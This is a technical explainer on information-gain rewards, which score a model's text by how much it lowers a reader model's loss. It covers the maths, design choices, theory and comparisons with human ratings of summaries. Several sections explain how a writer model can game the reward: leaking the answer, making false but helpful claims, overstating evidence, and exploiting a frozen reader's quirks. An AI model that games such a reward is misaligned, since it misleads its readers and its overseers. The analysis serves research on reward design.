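# Information-gain rewards: scoring text by how much it lowers a reader model's loss

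## What the reward is and how it is computed

An information-gain reward is a training signal for language models that write explanations, summaries, hints or intermediate reasoning. It scores a piece of writing by how reading it changes a second model's predictions of some further text. The score is positive if the predictions improve and negative if they get worse. This requires no person to grade the writing and no program to check an answer, which explains much of the recent interest. The best-known method for training a model to reason rewards correct final answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reported that such training raised one model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 77.9%. But that method needs questions with checkable answers. An information-gain reward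 needs only some text to predict, so in principle it extends to essays, long proofs and stories.

The writer is the model that produces the text being scored, and the reader is the model that must predict the target. The context is whatever the reader sees besides the writer's text. For a math problem, the context might be the question, the target the reference answer, and the writer's text a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For fiction, the context might be the story so far and the target the next passage.

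### From prediction to a number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a target, a program runs the reader over the context and then the target, and records the probability the reader gave each target token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. With base-2 logarithms the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 and 1/8 gives 3. The loss on the target is the sum of its token losses. The average over many examples is the cross-entropy, which developers minimise when they first train a language model on raw text.

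The baseline is the reader's loss on the target without the writer's text. Information gain is the baseline minus the loss with the text. Since loss is a negative log-probability, this comes to

gain = log q(target | context, text) − log q(target | context)

where q is the reader's probability and the upright bar means "given".

In a three-token example, the reader assigns the target's tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125 without the writer's text. The losses are 2, 1 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. With the text, the reader assigns each token a probability of 0.5, so the total loss is 3 bits. The gain is 3 bits, or an average of 1 bit per token. The first token contributes 1 bit and the third contributes 2, while the second contributes none because its probability is unchanged. Each bit of gain doubles the probability of the whole target, so 3 bits raise it from 1/64 to 1/8.

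The gain can be negative. *PrimeX* (2025) describes a dataset of people's opinions and their reasons for them. It scores a person's written explanation of one opinion by how much the explanation raises the log-probability that a 7-billion-parameter model assigns to the same person's answers on other questions. The score is often negative, because some explanations make the person's actual answers less likely under the model.

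Computing the reward takes little processing. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that one pass over the reference answer is enough, and the model never has to generate its own answer. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the training program cuts off the model's response just before its final answer, adds the reference answer there, and runs the result back through the model to get the reference answer's log-probability.

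Methods differ in how they turn token probabilities into a reward. Some divide the total loss by the number of tokens. For a single target this changes only the scale, but across a dataset it stops long answers from counting for more than short ones. Others drop the logarithm and use the probability itself, which works for short targets but fails for long ones. Suppose a text raises the reader's probability on every token of a 100-token target from 0.25 to 0.5. The loss falls from 200 bits to 100, but the probability of the whole target rises only from 2⁻²⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and both values are effectively zero as rewards. For this reason, Kwiatkowski and colleagues expect probability and log-probability rewards to diverge on long free-form answers.

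### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and is updated to score higher next time. Here the writer samples several texts for the same context, and the reader scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score to get that text's group-relative advantage. The update makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reader's baseline loss is 6 bits and four sampled texts bring it to 3, 4, 5 and 8 bits. The gains are 3, 2, 1 and −2, their mean is 1, and the advantages are 2, 1, 0 and −3. The third text lowered the reader's loss, but only by the group's average, so the update makes it neither more nor less likely.

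Subtracting the baseline separates how much a text helps the reader from how easy the target is. A loss of 3 bits alone doesn't show that the text helped, because an easy target might have had the same loss without it. Within a group, however, the subtraction doesn't change the advantages. All four texts share a context, a target and a reader, so they have the same baseline, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. A log-probability reward, which has no baseline subtracted, would give the four texts −3, −4, −5 and −8. Their mean is −5, so the advantages would again be 2, 1, 0 and −3.

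*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), which made the term "information gain" prominent in this setting, trained a model to write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. Its baseline is the prediction of a lagging copy of the model, which sees no thought and moves 0.1% of the way towards the current weights after every step. The paper argues that a frozen copy would end up too far from the model being trained, and that a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and invite degenerate strategies. But every thought in a group has the same baseline, and the update subtracts the group mean, so by the published equations the baseline cancels out. The lagging copy changes the logged reward, but each update is the same as it would be under a plain log-probability reward.

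The baseline matters when scores are used outside their group. A trainer who averages rewards over different contexts, or selects which examples to keep, needs it to avoid favouring easy targets. It is also needed to tell whether a text helped the reader at all. If all four texts in a group mislead the reader, with gains of −1, −2, −3 and −6, the advantages are again 2, 1, 0 and −3. The update then promotes the least harmful text, although the reader would have done better with no text. Only a rule based on the gain itself, such as discarding every text with a negative gain, would prevent this.

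Many implementations also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used. This keeps the order of the texts within a group but gives some questions more weight than others, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls "difficulty bias". With an information-gain reward, a group whose gains differ by hundredths of a bit ends up with advantages as large as a group whose gains differ by several bits, so tiny differences can affect the writer's training as much as large ones. Hatamizadeh and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They do divide each thought's contribution by its length, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* lists as a second bias because it penalizes each token of a long bad text less than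 each token of a short one.

### Four design choices

Experiments that share this formula can be quite different, as two more methods show. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a "teacher" to explain solutions to a "student" model. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a writer to describe which words could plausibly come next in a passage, and had another model guess the next token from that description.

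| Method | Reader | Reader sees the context? | Writer sees the target? | Reader frozen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | The writer itself | Yes | No | No | Log-probability minus a baseline |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | The writer itself | Yes | No | No | Log-probability (main variant) |
| Cetin and colleagues | A separate student | Yes | Yes | Yes | Log-probability, less a penalty |
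| Shen and colleagues | A separate scorer | No | No | Yes | Probability (core reward) |

The text has to be useful to whichever model reads it. When the same network writes and reads, a thought only has to help that network, and the reward does not encourage making it intelligible to anyone else. A copy of the writer is a slightly different reader, but it has the same knowledge and habits. With a separate reader, the text must be useful to at least one other set of weights. Cetin and colleagues wanted this because their aim was to produce explanations that other models could learn from.

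The meaning of the score depends on whether the reader model sees the context. If it does, it can predict well without using the writer's text. Shen and colleagues give the example of a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients and other medical staff all day. The passage breaks off at "Mary is a". A model that already favours "nurse" will give that word a high probability whatever text comes with the passage. They therefore hide the passage from the reader, so that any clue in it can affect the score only if the writer has put it into words. However, the writer can then score well by faithfully restating the passage, which adds nothing to it, so the gain no longer measures what the text adds to the context, as it would if the context were visible.

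The task is easier for a writer that has seen the target. Cetin and colleagues put both the question and its solution in the teacher's prompt, so the teacher never has to solve the problem and gets a usable signal from the first training step. A reward for correct answers, by contrast, gives a model nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. The risk of showing the writer the target is leakage, which is gain earned by stating or hinting at the target instead of giving grounds for it. In the extreme case, the teacher repeats the solution without explaining it, and the student predicts it almost perfectly. The penalty in the table is meant to discourage this. A writer that hasn't seen the target can also state the answer outright, but it first has to work it out or guess it.

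Freezing the reader also makes scores comparable over time. The same text gets the same score throughout training, so if the average score on the same examples rises, the texts must have changed. If the reader is also being trained, the rise could come from the texts or from the reader. The update that Kwiatkowski and colleagues use has two parts. One makes helpful reasoning more likely, and the other trains the model directly on the reference answer, as ordinary fine-tuning would. The reference answer's log-probability can then rise even if the reasoning contributes nothing. Hatamizadeh and colleagues leave out the second part and update only through the reasoning tokens, but their writer and reader share weights, so the reader still changes with every step. The drawback of a frozen reader is that the writer can learn to exploit its quirks to raise the score, since the reader never changes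 in response.

### Where the idea came from

This kind of measurement predates language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, revealing the right letter after each miss. In one game the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, counting spaces. Shannon's premise was that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to recite them, and that guessing reveals this knowledge. From such games he estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter once the reader can draw on the preceding hundred letters or so. He also found that the first guess was right 36 times in 100 when the guesser could see the two preceding letters, and 80 times in 100 when the guesser could see the preceding hundred. An information-gain reward makes much the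 same comparison, except that the extra text comes from a writer instead of the passage itself.

In 1998, Hovy and Lin used Shannon's guessing game to test summaries. Three people guessed a document letter by letter, one with the document at hand, one with a summary and one with nothing, and the summary was judged by how many guesses it saved. In *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022) replaced the people with GPT-2, an early language model, and based their measures on how much the summary lowered its loss. These measures extend an earlier one called BLANC. In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, Hongler and Emil (2025) apply the same comparison well beyond summaries. They propose judging a hint by how much better a model solves the problem with it than without it, and a new article by how much its key idea lowers a model's loss on other articles.

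A second source of the idea is the study of communication. In the Rational Speech Acts framework, a speaker chooses words by reasoning about what a listener will conclude from them, and the listener interprets the words by reasoning about the speaker. The essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* applies this to explanations of a model's predictions. By Bayes' rule, an explanation multiplies the listener's probability for an answer by the ratio of how likely the explanation would be if that answer were true to how likely it would be in general. An explanation that is equally likely whatever the answer has a ratio of 1 and leaves the listener's probabilities unchanged. For a listener that follows Bayes' rule, the logarithm of this ratio is exactly the information gain, also known in information theory as the pointwise mutual information between explanation and answer.

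## What theory says the reward pays for

For an ideal Bayesian reader, which knows the true probabilities, the average drop in loss over many examples is the mutual information between the text and the target, measured in bits. A language model predicts imperfectly, so the reward also depends on the model's errors, which account for nearly all of the reward in some common set-ups.

### Three parts of the gain

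Let p be the true distribution of the target, meaning how often each possible target follows a given context and text, and let q be the reader's distribution. Even a predictor that knew p would have some loss, because several targets may be possible. That minimum is the entropy, H. The reader's loss exceeds it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is the average of log p − log q when the targets follow p. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Statisticians use this identity to estimate mutual information, as in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025). Here it applies once before the reader sees the text and once after:

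loss before = H(target | context) + KL(before)

loss after = H(target | context, text) + KL(after)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the expected gain. The difference between the two entropies is, by definition, the mutual information between target and text given the context, so

expected gain = mutual information + KL(before) − KL(after)

The mutual information is new information, which would help even an ideal reader. KL(before) is the reader's error before seeing the text, and the reward includes this term for correcting that error. KL(after) is misreading, the error the reader still makes with the text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that their expected reward equals a fall in cross-entropy, which the equation above splits into these three terms.

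Suppose a reader must predict whether it will rain in a town where half of all days are wet, and it gives rain a probability of 25%. The writer passes on a forecast that is right nine times in ten. An ideal reader's loss would fall from 1 bit to 0.469, so the forecast provides 0.531 bits of new information. This reader's initial error adds 0.208 bits to its starting loss. It moves to 75% after a wet forecast and stays at 25% after a dry one, when the true probabilities are 90% and 10%. This under-reaction adds 0.105 bits to its final loss. The expected gain is therefore 0.531 + 0.208 − 0.105 = 0.634 bits.

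A training program measures only the total gain. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) propose estimating mutual information as this kind of difference between two losses. They point out that the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, because each loss overstates an entropy by an unknown amount. It still gave realistic estimates in their experiments, but they used models fitted to each of the two prediction tasks, and a frozen reader isn't fitted this way. They also prove that a lower bound estimated from N examples can't exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. For a million examples that is 47 bits, and a target of a few hundred tokens can easily carry more. So without further assumptions, a trainer can't certify how much of a large gain is new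 information.

### A writer that sees only the context

If a writer sees only the context that the reader sees, its text depends only on that context and random sampling. The text therefore gives no evidence about which target occurred to anyone who has the context. This means the mutual information between text and target, given the context, is zero, and any reward comes from reducing the reader's error. That includes reward for supplying facts that the writer learned in training and the reader did not, because the true distribution already reflects those facts.

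A target might have two possible values, whose true probabilities given the context are 0.9 and 0.1. The reader assigns 0.5 to each, and the writer's text moves the reader to the true probabilities. In 90% of examples the likelier value occurs and the gain is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. In the other 10% the gain is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, so the text scores badly even though it is accurate. The average gain is 0.53 bits, the same as the gain from new information in the weather example, although this writer had no forecast or other private evidence.

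In mathematics the answer follows from the question, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. The mutual information between the text and the answer, given the question, can't exceed that entropy, so even a writer that has read the solution adds no Shannon information, except about the solution's wording. Rewards for mathematical reasoning therefore come almost entirely from correcting the reader model's errors.

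A context-only writer cannot earn a positive average reward from a reader whose probabilities before reading equal the average of its probabilities after reading, taken over the texts the writer might send. A Bayesian reader that knows how the writer behaves has this property, because if it could foresee becoming more convinced, it should be more convinced already. For such a reader, the error before reading is never larger than the average error after, so the gain is at most the mutual information, which is zero for a context-only writer. *ML-PWS* (2025) uses this limit on the gain to obtain a guaranteed lower bound on the information shared by experimental time series. The bound turns negative when the model's mismatch with the data exceeds the true information. The second proposition of Hatamizadeh and colleagues applies the same inequality to averages over a model's thoughts.

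If a writer that sees only the context earns a positive average gain, its reader therefore falls short of this ideal. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for a related property, which is that a Bayesian's starting belief should not predict how that belief will change. It regresses the change in a model's belief on the model's starting belief.

All this assumes that the reader model is given the context. When it isn't, as in the method of Shen and colleagues, any information about the target that the text passes on from the context counts as new. The most the text can pass on this way is everything the context reveals about the target.

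### Usable information

Shannon's theory of information assigns zero to a worked solution. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, attribute this to Shannon's assumption that the predictor has unlimited computation. Their main example is an encrypted message. An unlimited predictor can break the cipher, so in Shannon's theory the encrypted and decrypted messages contain the same information about the sender's plans, even though any real reader can use only the decrypted one.

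Their definition replaces the ideal predictor with a predictive family, a set of prediction rules such as all the functions one neural network can compute with different weights. The entropy relative to the family is the lowest average loss that any rule in it achieves. Usable information is the lowest loss without the text minus the lowest loss with it. If the family contains every possible rule, the result is Shannon's mutual information.

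The data processing inequality says that, under Shannon's definition, processing a text can never increase its information about something else. Usable information violates this rule, because decrypting a message raises its usable information from roughly zero to a large amount. A chain of thought makes a hard question easier in much the same way. The writer has done computation that the reader can't do in a single pass, so the reader predicts better. The quantity that fits this case is the usable information a text adds beyond what the context already provides, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of this kind.

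Usable information also depends on direction. Two large primes make their product easy to predict, but the product is almost no practical help in predicting the primes. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated from samples with guarantees if the predictive family is simple enough, whereas Shannon's mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate that way.

An information-gain reward isn't quite the same as usable information. The definition of usable information picks the best rule in the family twice, once for predicting without the text and once for predicting with it. It also requires the family to include rules that ignore the text, so usable information is never negative. A frozen reader is a single rule chosen before the writer's training began. It can't adapt to the writer, so misleading texts can push the expected reward below zero. The reward can also miss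 information that a reader of the same size would pick up if it were retrained on the writer's texts.

Usable information depends on the family of readers, so a text can carry more of it for machines without carrying more for people. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for this in over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They had one language model decide whether to select or pass on each listing, and fine-tuned another to predict the decision with and without the listing's text. In listings from before ChatGPT's release, the text supplied 0.645 bits about the decision, out of a possible 1. In later listings, it supplied 0.143 bits more. When they had a language model rephrase old listings without changing the facts, the information rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished wording doesn't explain the change.

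Human respondents showed no comparable rise: their estimate was 0.015 bits lower for the later listings, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.014. That figure depends on people's own guesses about how predictable their choices were. The study is observational, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the shift, but it does show that the two quantities can move separately in ordinary commercial text.

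### A writer that has seen the target

The reader's loss can't fall below zero, so the gain on a target can't exceed the baseline loss. Copying the target, the extreme case of leakage, earns all or nearly all of that maximum. A good explanation can at best match the copy, and it usually scores lower because it leaves some uncertainty about the answer or its exact wording.

Even without copying the target, the writer earns a reward for any text that leads the reader to give the target a higher probability, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the question is 17 × 23 and the reader is split evenly between 381 and 391. The writer could point out that the product must end in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21. This is true but earns nothing, because both candidates end in 1. The writer could instead claim that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 3 always ends in 91. This is false (27 × 13 =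 351), but it favours 391, the right answer, and earns up to 1 bit if the reader believes it.

Rewarding mutual information directly would not help either. Mutual information measures how reliably a text indicates its target, and a consistent lie does this as well as the truth. For example, a witness who always names the wrong one of two suspects gives a full bit of information to anyone who knows the witness's habit.

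When the context leaves the target uncertain, a writer that has seen the target is also rewarded for overstating the evidence for it. In the weather example, half of all days are wet. A writer that saw only the context and always argued for rain would lose heavily on dry days. A writer that knows the outcome can argue on a wet day that rain was inevitable, raising the reader's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.99 and earning 0.99 bits. On a dry day it can argue the opposite and earn the same. Its explanations tell the reader which outcome occurred but badly misrepresent how strongly the context supported it.

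### Honest forecasts and useful messages

The reward uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score, judged by its own beliefs, by reporting those beliefs truthfully. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so any untruthful report has a lower expected score.

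A forecaster's expected loss is the entropy of its belief plus the KL divergence of its report from that belief. Only the divergence depends on the report, and it is zero when the report matches the belief. If the forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.9, reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. Reporting 0.7 raises the expected loss to 0.64 bits, and reporting 0.99 raises it to 0.68 bits.

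In an information-gain reward, the reader makes the forecast by converting the writer's message into probabilities. A context-only writer scores best when the reader's probabilities match its own, but it may get a better match by exaggerating than by being honest. Suppose the writer puts the probability of an event at 0.7, and the reader under-reacts to what it reads. The phrase "70% likely" moves the reader only to 0.55, while "certain" moves it to 0.7. The exaggeration then has the higher expected score, by 0.07 bits, so reinforcement learning would favour it even if nobody intended that.

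The guarantee can extend to messages under stricter conditions. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations* describes peer prediction, a mechanism from 2005 that rewards a reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's. It rewards honesty because the mechanism itself turns each report into a forecast, so a false report leads to a worse forecast. To do this, it needs the prior probabilities and the statistical link between what reviewers observe and the quality of the work. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to translate texts into numerical reports, but its proof of truthfulness requires the model to be perfect.

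The guarantee for metrics based on mutual information is also approximate. Distorting a text can raise the estimate of its mutual information with a reference, though not the true value. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) bounds the gain from manipulation by the error of the estimate. For an information-gain reward, that error is KL(before) − KL(after), and training the writer pushes it up along with the rest of the reward.

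Economists study the writer's position under the name Bayesian persuasion. A sender decides in advance which signals to send in which circumstances. The receiver knows this policy, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. Frey and Ethayarajh consider a receiver limited to a given family of prediction rules. They prove that if both sides have the logarithmic score as their payoff, a sender that maximises usable information also maximises the best expected payoff the receiver can reach. But to reach it, the receiver must use the rule in the family that best suits the sender's signals. A frozen reader may not use that rule, because it learned from other writers' text and isn't refitted as the writer's habits change.

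### Confidence and correctness

Some methods use "information gain" to mean the fall in the reader's own entropy, or how much more certain the reader becomes. Computing this doesn't require a target, which is useful when no reference answer exists. For a reader whose probabilities are always right, the expected fall in entropy equals the expected gain on the target, because both equal the mutual information between the text and the target.

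For other readers the difference can be large. Suppose a text lowers the reader's probability for the right answer from 0.5 to 0.01. The reader's entropy falls by 0.92 bits, so an entropy reward would be positive, but the gain on the target is −5.64 bits. A text that moves the probability back from 0.01 to 0.5 gains 5.64 bits on the target, but an entropy reward would penalise it for raising the entropy.

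Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to search for documents. In their theory, information gain is a fall in entropy, which they measure by sampling several answers with and without the retrieved evidence and grouping those that mean the same thing. They note that this measure can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. For training, they instead reward the change in log-probability of the group containing the correct answer, and also reward a correct final answer.

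The gains from successive steps add up to the total change between the reader's first belief and its last. This has been proved for the entropy version and also holds for the gain on the target. A writer therefore can't increase its total by splitting an explanation into more steps, or by misleading the reader and then correcting the mistake. This protection disappears if the training program counts only positive gains.

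### Bits and decisions

People usually want an explanation in order to decide something, and bits track decisions poorly. Take a reader that must choose between two options and picks the one with the higher probability:

| Probability of the right option | Gain on the target (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | Reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.01 | −5.64 | 0.92 | From a tie to wrong |
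| 0.01 to 0.50 | 5.64 | −0.92 | From wrong to a tie |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 3.32 | −0.39 | Wrong both times |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.29 | 0 | From wrong to right |

If a reader picks the more probable of two options, text that raises the right option's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gets a reward of 3.3 bits, even though the reader still picks the wrong one. Text that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 gets only 0.29 bits, but it makes the reader switch to the right option. A writer trained on this reward therefore gains more than ten times as much from the change that doesn't affect the choice.

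In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the value of information by how much it improves a decision. They specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state and a payoff for every combination of action and state. The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of a rational agent that has it, minus the expected payoff of the best action chosen on the prior alone.

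Their first result parallels the zero reward for a writer that has only the context. An explanation computed from a case's features and a model's prediction has no value to a rational agent that already has both. Offering people such explanations, they argue, assumes that people don't make full use of the information they have. They describe two ways this can happen. Some agents work from a degraded version of the evidence, and an explanation can help by making the right probabilities easier to reach. Others have the right probabilities but choose badly. An information-gain reward captures only the first kind of help, because it depends only on the reader's probabilities.

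The same theory links the reward to decisions. Every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the utility that the best action under that forecast would have produced. With two states, all of these rules are combinations of simple ones, each with a single threshold at which the best action changes. The logarithmic rule combines simple rules with every threshold between 0 and 1, and gives the most weight to thresholds near the two ends.

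So the 3.3 bits in the table are useful to a person whose threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.10. One of the paper's examples is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. If the physician would order one at any probability above 5%, moving a true case from 0.01 to 0.10 gets the patient tested. A trainer who knows the threshold could reward that decision directly, but then every text that leaves the reader on the same side of the threshold would get the same reward. This brings back the sparse signal that information-gain rewards are supposed to avoid. If the decisions are unknown or varied, rewarding bits is a reasonable hedge.

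Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their measures to earlier experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from what the highlights conveyed. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 points and 1 point. Their analysis suggests this was because most of the explanations added little to what people's unaided judgments already contained.

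### What a guarantee would need

The expected gain equals the new information only if KL(before) and KL(after) cancel. Barring coincidence, this requires both to be zero, meaning that the reader's probabilities are the true ones with and without the text. This is stricter than the usual test of calibration, which checks that events given a probability of 50% happen half the time. Suppose a reader says 50% on every question, while the true probability is 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. The reader passes the usual test, yet a writer could still earn 0.53 bits per question by correcting it.

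The reader would also have to be well calibrated on the texts that the writer produces after training. Good calibration on ordinary human explanations is weak evidence of this, because training selects texts for their effect on this particular reader. Hu and colleagues similarly concede that their proof that information never hurts on average holds for ideal Bayesian updating, and they expect real models to do worse when they retrieve misleading documents. They treat the resulting negative rewards as a useful penalty, which seems right as long as there is a correct target to measure the harm against.

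If a reader met the strict condition, a writer that sees only the context would also have an expected gain of zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a writer that helps a weaker reader by reasoning on its behalf. Usable information does apply to that case. It measures how much a text could help a family of readers, whether or not the text is sound.

Any guarantee also needs a fixed distribution of targets, because the derivation compares two losses on the same targets and assumes that the writer can't influence them. This holds for a finished source document, a reference answer or a chapter that is already written. It fails if the writer later produces the target, or if the target is a person's reply to the writer's text. The writer can then lower the reader's loss by making the target more predictable, for instance by steering a conversation towards stock answers.

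## Scoring finished text: reader-loss measures against human ratings

The simplest way to test a reader-loss score is to apply it to existing text. Researchers collect summaries, reviews or explanations, measure how much each one helps a reader model, and compare the results with human ratings. A high correlation shows that, among texts that weren't written to raise the score, the ones people rate higher tend to score higher. It doesn't show what happens once a writer is trained on the score, because training pushes the writer toward the highest-scoring text it can find, which may be unlike anything in the sample. A low correlation is more informative, provided the human ratings are reliable.

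### Filling gaps with a summary at hand

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, scored summaries with BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on either side. Their program goes through a document sentence by sentence, hiding every sixth word unless it has fewer than four letters. It then shifts the starting point and repeats until each longer word has been hidden once. BERT fills every gap twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops of the same length. The BLANC score is BERT's accuracy with the summary minus its accuracy with the full stops. If BERT fills 1,000 gaps and gets 120 right only with the summary and 40 right only with the full stops, the score is 0.08. Scores typically lie between 0 and 0.3.

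BLANC counts BERT's correct guesses instead of adding up log-probabilities. So a summary that raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 40% gets no credit for that word if BERT still gives another word a higher probability.

Ten trained annotators rated 555 machine-written summaries of news articles on a five-point scale. BLANC's rank correlation with their average rating was about 0.35. About three in ten annotators matched the rest of the group no better than BLANC did. ROUGE, the standard measure, did about as well as BLANC, but it counts words shared with a human-written reference summary, which BLANC doesn't need. When the sample also included 300 human-written summaries, BLANC's correlation fell to 0.22, while a much cruder statistic that only compares word frequencies in the summary and the document reached 0.28.

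*Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with German versions of BERT. Two linguists and 24 crowd workers rated each of 50 summaries of posts from a telephone company's customer forum. BLANC's correlation with ratings of how much of the source's information a summary kept was 0.49 for the linguists and 0.41 for the crowd workers. ROUGE correlated less well than BLANC with the linguists' ratings, but its single-word version correlated better with the crowd workers' ratings. The BLANC figures are the best from 72 configurations tested on these same 50 summaries, so a configuration fixed in advance would probably do less well. All the summaries consisted of text copied from the posts, so the results don't show how BLANC would score paraphrase in German.

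### Predicting the whole document

Egan and colleagues replaced gap-filling with the loss itself. Let I(D) be the reader's total loss on a document D, I(D | S) its loss with the summary S in front, and I(D | D) its loss when the document itself comes first. Their two measures are

Information Difference = I(D) − I(D | S)

Shannon Score = [I(D) − I(D | S)] / [I(D) − I(D | D)]

Information Difference is the information gain when the target is the document itself. The Shannon Score divides that gain by the gain from the full document, so a summary scores 0 if it doesn't help the reader model predict the document and 1 if it helps as much as a complete copy. In a sample of 100 news articles, no human-written summary scored above 0.4.

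One of their examples is an article about a gray whale's record migration. GPT-2's loss on the article was 580 by itself, 482 when it followed a good one-sentence summary and 52 when it followed a copy of itself. The good summary therefore has an Information Difference of 98 and a Shannon Score of 98/528, or 0.19. A grammatical but nonsensical sentence built from the article's vocabulary lowered the loss to 540. Its Information Difference is 40, about two-fifths of the good summary's, although it gives a human reader no true information about the whale.

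Egan and colleagues compared the measures with human judgment on SummEval, a collection of 1,700 summaries that 17 systems wrote for 100 news articles. Three experts rated every summary for coherence (how well its sentences fit together), consistency (whether it matches the facts in the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content). The table shows Kendall correlations between each measure's ranking of the 17 systems and the experts' ranking. A Kendall correlation is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Values above 0.36 are statistically significant here.

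| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Information Difference had the highest correlation of the measures compared for both coherence and relevance. Its correlation of 0.66 for relevance means it ordered 113 of the 136 pairs of systems as the experts did. But for consistency, it did no better than the measure in the last row, which is only how much a system copies.

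The improvement over BLANC comes mostly from the reader and the prediction task, and less from the use of log-probabilities. When Egan and colleagues kept GPT-2 but counted correct guesses, as BLANC does, the correlation with relevance was still 0.56. Larger versions of GPT-2 did slightly worse than the smallest on relevance. The original GPT, which was trained only on books, had a correlation of just 0.21.

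The results were weaker on two older collections, whose human scores measure how much of a reference summary's content a system covered. Information Difference had Spearman correlations across systems of 0.30 and 0.48, neither significant. ROUGE-1 exceeded 0.9 on both, though it had an advantage because it compares texts with the same kind of reference that the human scores used.

GPT-2 also predicted each sentence without the ones before it, because it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time. A summary could therefore get credit for facts that anyone reading the article in order would already know. When GPT-2 was given one preceding sentence, Information Difference's correlation with relevance fell from 0.66 to 0.54 and with coherence from 0.47 to 0.35, while its correlation with consistency rose slightly. With only 17 systems, these shifts may be noise, but they fit the earlier point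 that a gain depends on what the reader already has.

### Longer and more extractive summaries

Reader-loss scores have an obvious reason to favour long summaries. Each added sentence may help with some part of the document, and nothing in the formula charges for it. Copying pays too, because a sentence in the summary makes the same sentence in the document almost free to predict. Both tendencies appear in the 1,700 SummEval summaries, where Egan and colleagues computed Spearman correlations with length and with the average length of copied passages:

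| Score or rating | Summary length | Length of copied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Shannon Score | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Experts: coherence | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Experts: consistency | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Experts: fluency | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Experts: relevance | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The experts had some reason to like copied text, because systems that copy rarely invent facts. Both scores depended heavily on length, but the experts' ratings barely did.

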